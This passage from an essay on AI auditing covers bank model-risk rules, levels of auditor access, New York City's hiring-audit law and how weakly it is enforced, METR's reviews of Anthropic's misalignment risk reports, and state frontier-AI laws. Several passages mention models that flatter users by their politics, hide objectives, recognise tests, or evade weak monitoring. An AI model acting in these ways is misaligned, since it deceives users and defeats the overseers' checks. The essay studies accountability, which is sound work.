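If the bank were a large American one, the new guidance would apply to its boosted-tree model but not to the language model that reads applicants' letters, which is the model its staff understand least. regreport.info's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026) also quotes the FDIC as saying of the new guidance that "non-compliance will not result in supervisory criticism". The old guidance wasn't law either, but examiners could criticise a bank for falling short of it.

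Large banks will probably keep their validators, because bad models lose them money. Validators kept for that reason will do more to protect the bank from unpaid loans than to protect applicants from wrongful refusals.

### What an auditor can conclude from each kind of access

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, compare auditors who see different parts of a system. With *black-box access*, an auditor can only submit inputs and look at the outputs. With *white-box access*, she can examine the whole model, including its weights, and retrain it. *Outside-the-box access* gives her the surrounding evidence, such as training data, documentation and the company's own test results. Applied to the bank's boosted-tree model:

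| Access | What the auditor can do | What she still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Change one fact in many files and count the decisions that change | Whether rare faults exist that her files didn't trigger |
| White-box | Search the trees for conditions that cause strange refusals | Why the developers built the model this way |
| Outside-the-box | See which loans the company trained the model on and which test results it ignored | Whether the model behaves as the documents describe |

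Suppose a programming error makes the system refuse everyone whose debt is exactly €9,999, and this affects one application in 100,000. An auditor who submits 3,000 randomly chosen files has about a 3% chance of including such an applicant. If she can search the trees, she can find the condition without guessing the amount.

Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor checking whether a language model flatters users by changing its answers to suit their politics. If she sees only the outputs, she can collect conversations in which it doesn't, but the next one might be different. With access to the model's internals, she can train a second program to tell conservative users from liberal ones using the numbers inside the model. If no such program succeeds, that is stronger evidence that the model doesn't flatter users this way, because it can hardly adapt to a difference it doesn't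 represent internally. However, the second program might also have failed because it was too weak.

Anthropic's blind auditing exercise fits this argument, since the only team restricted to questions and answers was the only one that missed the hidden objective.

Outputs still have an advantage over documents because they come from the system itself. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit should include at least black-box access, and that the results of such testing are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice. That claim is too strong, because Volkswagen's cars behaved differently in the laboratory than on the road, and a provider could give the auditor a different version from the one customers use. The auditor should therefore submit her test cases through the same channel as real applications.

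Companies object that giving auditors deeper access could leak trade secrets or the model. In 2021 Google told the European Union that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated and describe several safeguards against leaks. A company can run the auditor's analyses on its own computers without letting her copy the model, or bring her into a secure room on its premises, as nuclear facilities do for international inspectors. Financial auditors also sign confidentiality agreements, and an auditor with a reputation to protect may be less likely to leak than an engineer a rival is trying to hire.

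### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City was the first place to require independent bias audits of commercial hiring software. Under Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, an employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates must have an independent auditor test the tool every year, post a summary of the results on its website, and tell candidates about the tool. The law covers only hiring and promotion, so it would not apply to a tool that a bank uses to choose borrowers.

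The audit's main figure is the *impact ratio*:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. She calculates the ratio by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. Suppose 600 people apply to the bank and the tool passes 170 of them on to an interview:

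| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 200 | 60 | 30% | 1.00 |
| White women | 200 | 60 | 30% | 1.00 |
| Black men | 100 | 30 | 30% | 1.00 |
| Black women | 100 | 20 | 20% | 0.67 |

US employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. If the auditor compared only women with men, the ratio would be 0.89, and if she compared only Black with white applicants, it would be 0.83. Both are above 0.8, so the law's combined categories of sex and race are valuable. But they also produce small groups. If ten Black women applied and two were selected, the ratio would again be 0.67, and selecting one more would raise it to 1.00.

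The ratio can also make a large difference look small. If a tool selects 98% of men and 92% of women, the ratio is 0.94, although the tool rejects women four times as often as men. The ratio also doesn't measure whether the tool picks people who would do the job well, because a tool that chose at random would score close to 1.00 in any large group.

In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) found problems with the ratios, the reliability of the data and the range of people the audits include. They work for a company that sells software for these audits, so they have experience with the law's tests and a commercial interest in more extensive ones. The law doesn't require audits to cover age or disability, and it sets no minimum ratio. An employer could post a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool, although the result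 might help someone sue for discrimination.

Few employers posted anything. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for audits and notices from 391 employers. The students found audits from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices from 13. Outsiders can't tell how many of the others broke the law, because an employer can decide privately that its tool isn't covered. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that the city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer can therefore conclude that its tool is exempt because its recruiters give the score slightly less weight than that.

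Wright and colleagues call finding no audit "null compliance", because it doesn't show whether the employer needed one. Nearly all the ratios they found were above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but employers with worse results also had more reason to decide that the law didn't apply to them.

### The Comptroller's audit of the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a report on how New York City had enforced Local Law 144 up to June 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies that had posted bias audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. These concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and what the companies had posted, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY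 State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

The figures count problems, so the 17 could come from fewer than 17 companies, and the Comptroller called them potential problems. Even so, the city had missed nearly all of them. DLA Piper reports that the city hadn't used its own enforcement workbook or consulted its technology office when deciding whether companies had complied. The city had also looked only at companies that had posted an audit, which were the least likely to be ignoring the law altogether.

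Otherwise the city mostly waited for complaints, and it received two in two years, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. The Comptroller's staff made 12 test calls to the city's hotline, and only three reached the right department. One caller was told to complain to the employer instead. If real complaints were misdirected as often, people might have tried to make about eight. That is still very few for a city with millions of workers, but a candidate who never hears back from an employer can't tell that a tool rejected her, let alone that the tool lacked an audit.

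The city replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to clarify its instructions, train staff, track complaints and consult its technology office. Timko and Schmidt report that it declined to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations that no one has complained about, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had identified.

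The refusals matter more than the promises because the law's main weakness is that hardly anyone is in a position to suspect a violation, and a better hotline will help only those who already do. The city could test this cheaply by writing to 100 large employers that have posted no audit and asking which hiring tools they use and why the law doesn't cover them. An employer that breaks the law faces a penalty only if someone notices, and it can then be as much as $1,500 per violation per day.

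### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Developers of the most advanced models have started to invite outsiders to check their evidence, although no law yet requires it. Anthropic publishes reports on the risk of catastrophic harm from its models, and METR, a non-profit evaluator, reviews parts of them. In its review of the February 2026 report, METR (2026) judged that the section on AI automating research did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low.

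The next report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), came out in August. Its section on misalignment, which means models pursuing aims their developers didn't intend, raised the company's rating of the risk from "very low" to "low". The argument rests on several claims, including that the models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, that Anthropic would probably have noticed severe misalignment, and that its safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm. One limitation the report lists is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

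In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion in October. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, based mainly on the limits of what the models could do and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

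This agreement is weaker than it sounds. The argument that a model is safe because it can't do much harm no longer holds once the next model can do more, whereas a company that relies on working safeguards can test them again on the next model.

METR's reviewers saw an internal version of the risk report, which contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. Because of those examples, the reviewers thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

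The reviewers call their work relatively lightweight because they relied solely on the internal report. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any of it, but made no redactions, and the reviewers say their conclusions didn't change during the company's checks. The veto still matters because readers probably wouldn't have heard of a review that Anthropic had blocked.

Anthropic then announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR would have better access, similar to an employee's. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six people received company equipment and desks, and Anthropic kept the right to require some redactions.

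Anthropic says it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety. Some of the information could help people misuse its models, and some, such as how much computing power it uses, is commercially sensitive. It therefore shows this information to evaluators, who publish their reasoning and conclusions. It asks that evaluators have the necessary expertise and hold no equity in the company they assess.

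The first results under the new terms appeared on 5 November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, and it published a table describing the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

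In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It cited its expectations about future models and its overall rate of progress, so it isn't clear how much METR's review contributed.

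METR now has nearly the access of an internal auditor, although Anthropic doesn't employ it. It can question the company and publish a judgement, which covers much of what Bovens asks of a forum, but any consequences have to come from Anthropic, its customers or a government. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Because the main evidence is redacted, other researchers can't check METR's estimate or repeat the work behind it.

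### Audits and incident reports under state law

Three American states, Illinois, New York and California, have passed laws for developers of the most powerful models. Only the Illinois law, SB 315, requires audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The deadlines for New York and California come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
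|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |

The Illinois audits apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They start on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies if that is later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Carahsoft reports that the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, and that the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days and send them to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The fine is up to $1 million for a first violation, or 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the threshold, and up to $3 million for later ones. Latham & Watkins note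 that only the attorney general can enforce the law.

An Illinois auditor will answer a narrower question than METR, which asked whether the risk was low. The auditor will check whether the developer met the law's requirements, including those in the safety framework the developer wrote for itself, and whether its internal controls work. A developer that promises little will pass more easily than one that promises a lot. The auditor can still catch a company that promised to test every model before release and skipped one.

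Incident reports are cheaper than audits and start with something that has gone wrong, but they depend on the developer noticing the incident and deciding it is serious enough to report. OpenAI kept quiet for weeks about its agents' use of a German wiki, and a 72-hour deadline would have helped only if the episode had counted as a critical safety incident. None of these laws would require anyone to report that a bank's model had wrongly refused 400 people.

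### The case against mandatory audits

The simplest objection is cost. Suppose an audit of a credit model costs €50,000 regardless of the lender's size. A bank with 50,000 applications pays €1 per application, while a small lender with 1,000 pays €50. The small lender may give up its model and return to judging applicants by hand, which isn't necessarily fairer, as Amsterdam's test of its caseworkers showed. A revenue threshold like the one in Illinois avoids this problem by exempting small companies, but their customers go without the protection.

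Another objection is that there is no agreement on what an AI audit should contain. Financial auditors check accounts against rules their profession has developed over generations, but Casper and colleagues found no widely adopted norms for AI audits in January 2024. Local Law 144 specifies a formula, but *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the law leaves auditors to decide what access and evidence they need and how to interpret the results. If two auditors can follow the law and still reach opposite conclusions about the same tool, an employer has an incentive to hire the more lenient one.

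*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (January 2026), by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, presents a procedure meant to fill this gap. It sets out who is responsible for each stage of a system's life, what to ask each of them, how to rate the system against good practice and how to write the report. The researchers tried it on a tool that tags business documents at a large company and one that helps a public agency allocate housing support, and they interviewed experts. They report early evidence that the procedure is usable in both settings and identifies problems specific to each system. Two cases can't show how many problems it misses, or whether different teams using it would reach the same conclusion.

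The most serious objection is that companies buy audits for reassurance. Raji and colleagues warn that an internal audit can become reputation management, and a hired firm that wants next year's contract faces similar pressure. A lenient audit may do more harm than no audit, because it gives the bank a certificate to show applicants and judges.

The best evidence on this comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that these auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when true emissions were usually higher. In a two-year experiment, the researchers randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of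 their measurements. The auditors' reports became much more truthful, and the factories cut their pollution.

A smokestack reading is easier to repeat than a judgement about a language model, so the results may not fully apply to AI audits. But the experiment suggests that letting the audited company pick its auditor is a bigger problem than requiring audits. Illinois only partly addresses this problem, because it bars auditors with a financial interest in the developer but still has the developer hire the auditor.

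Gujarat's approach would be fairly easy to copy for a model like the bank's. The supervisor could collect a fee from every lender, assign each one an auditor at random and have a second auditor repeat one audit in ten. The repeat audits would add roughly 10% to the cost. Much of the work, such as rescoring files without the late bill, produces the same result whoever does it, so a lenient auditor would run a real risk of being caught.
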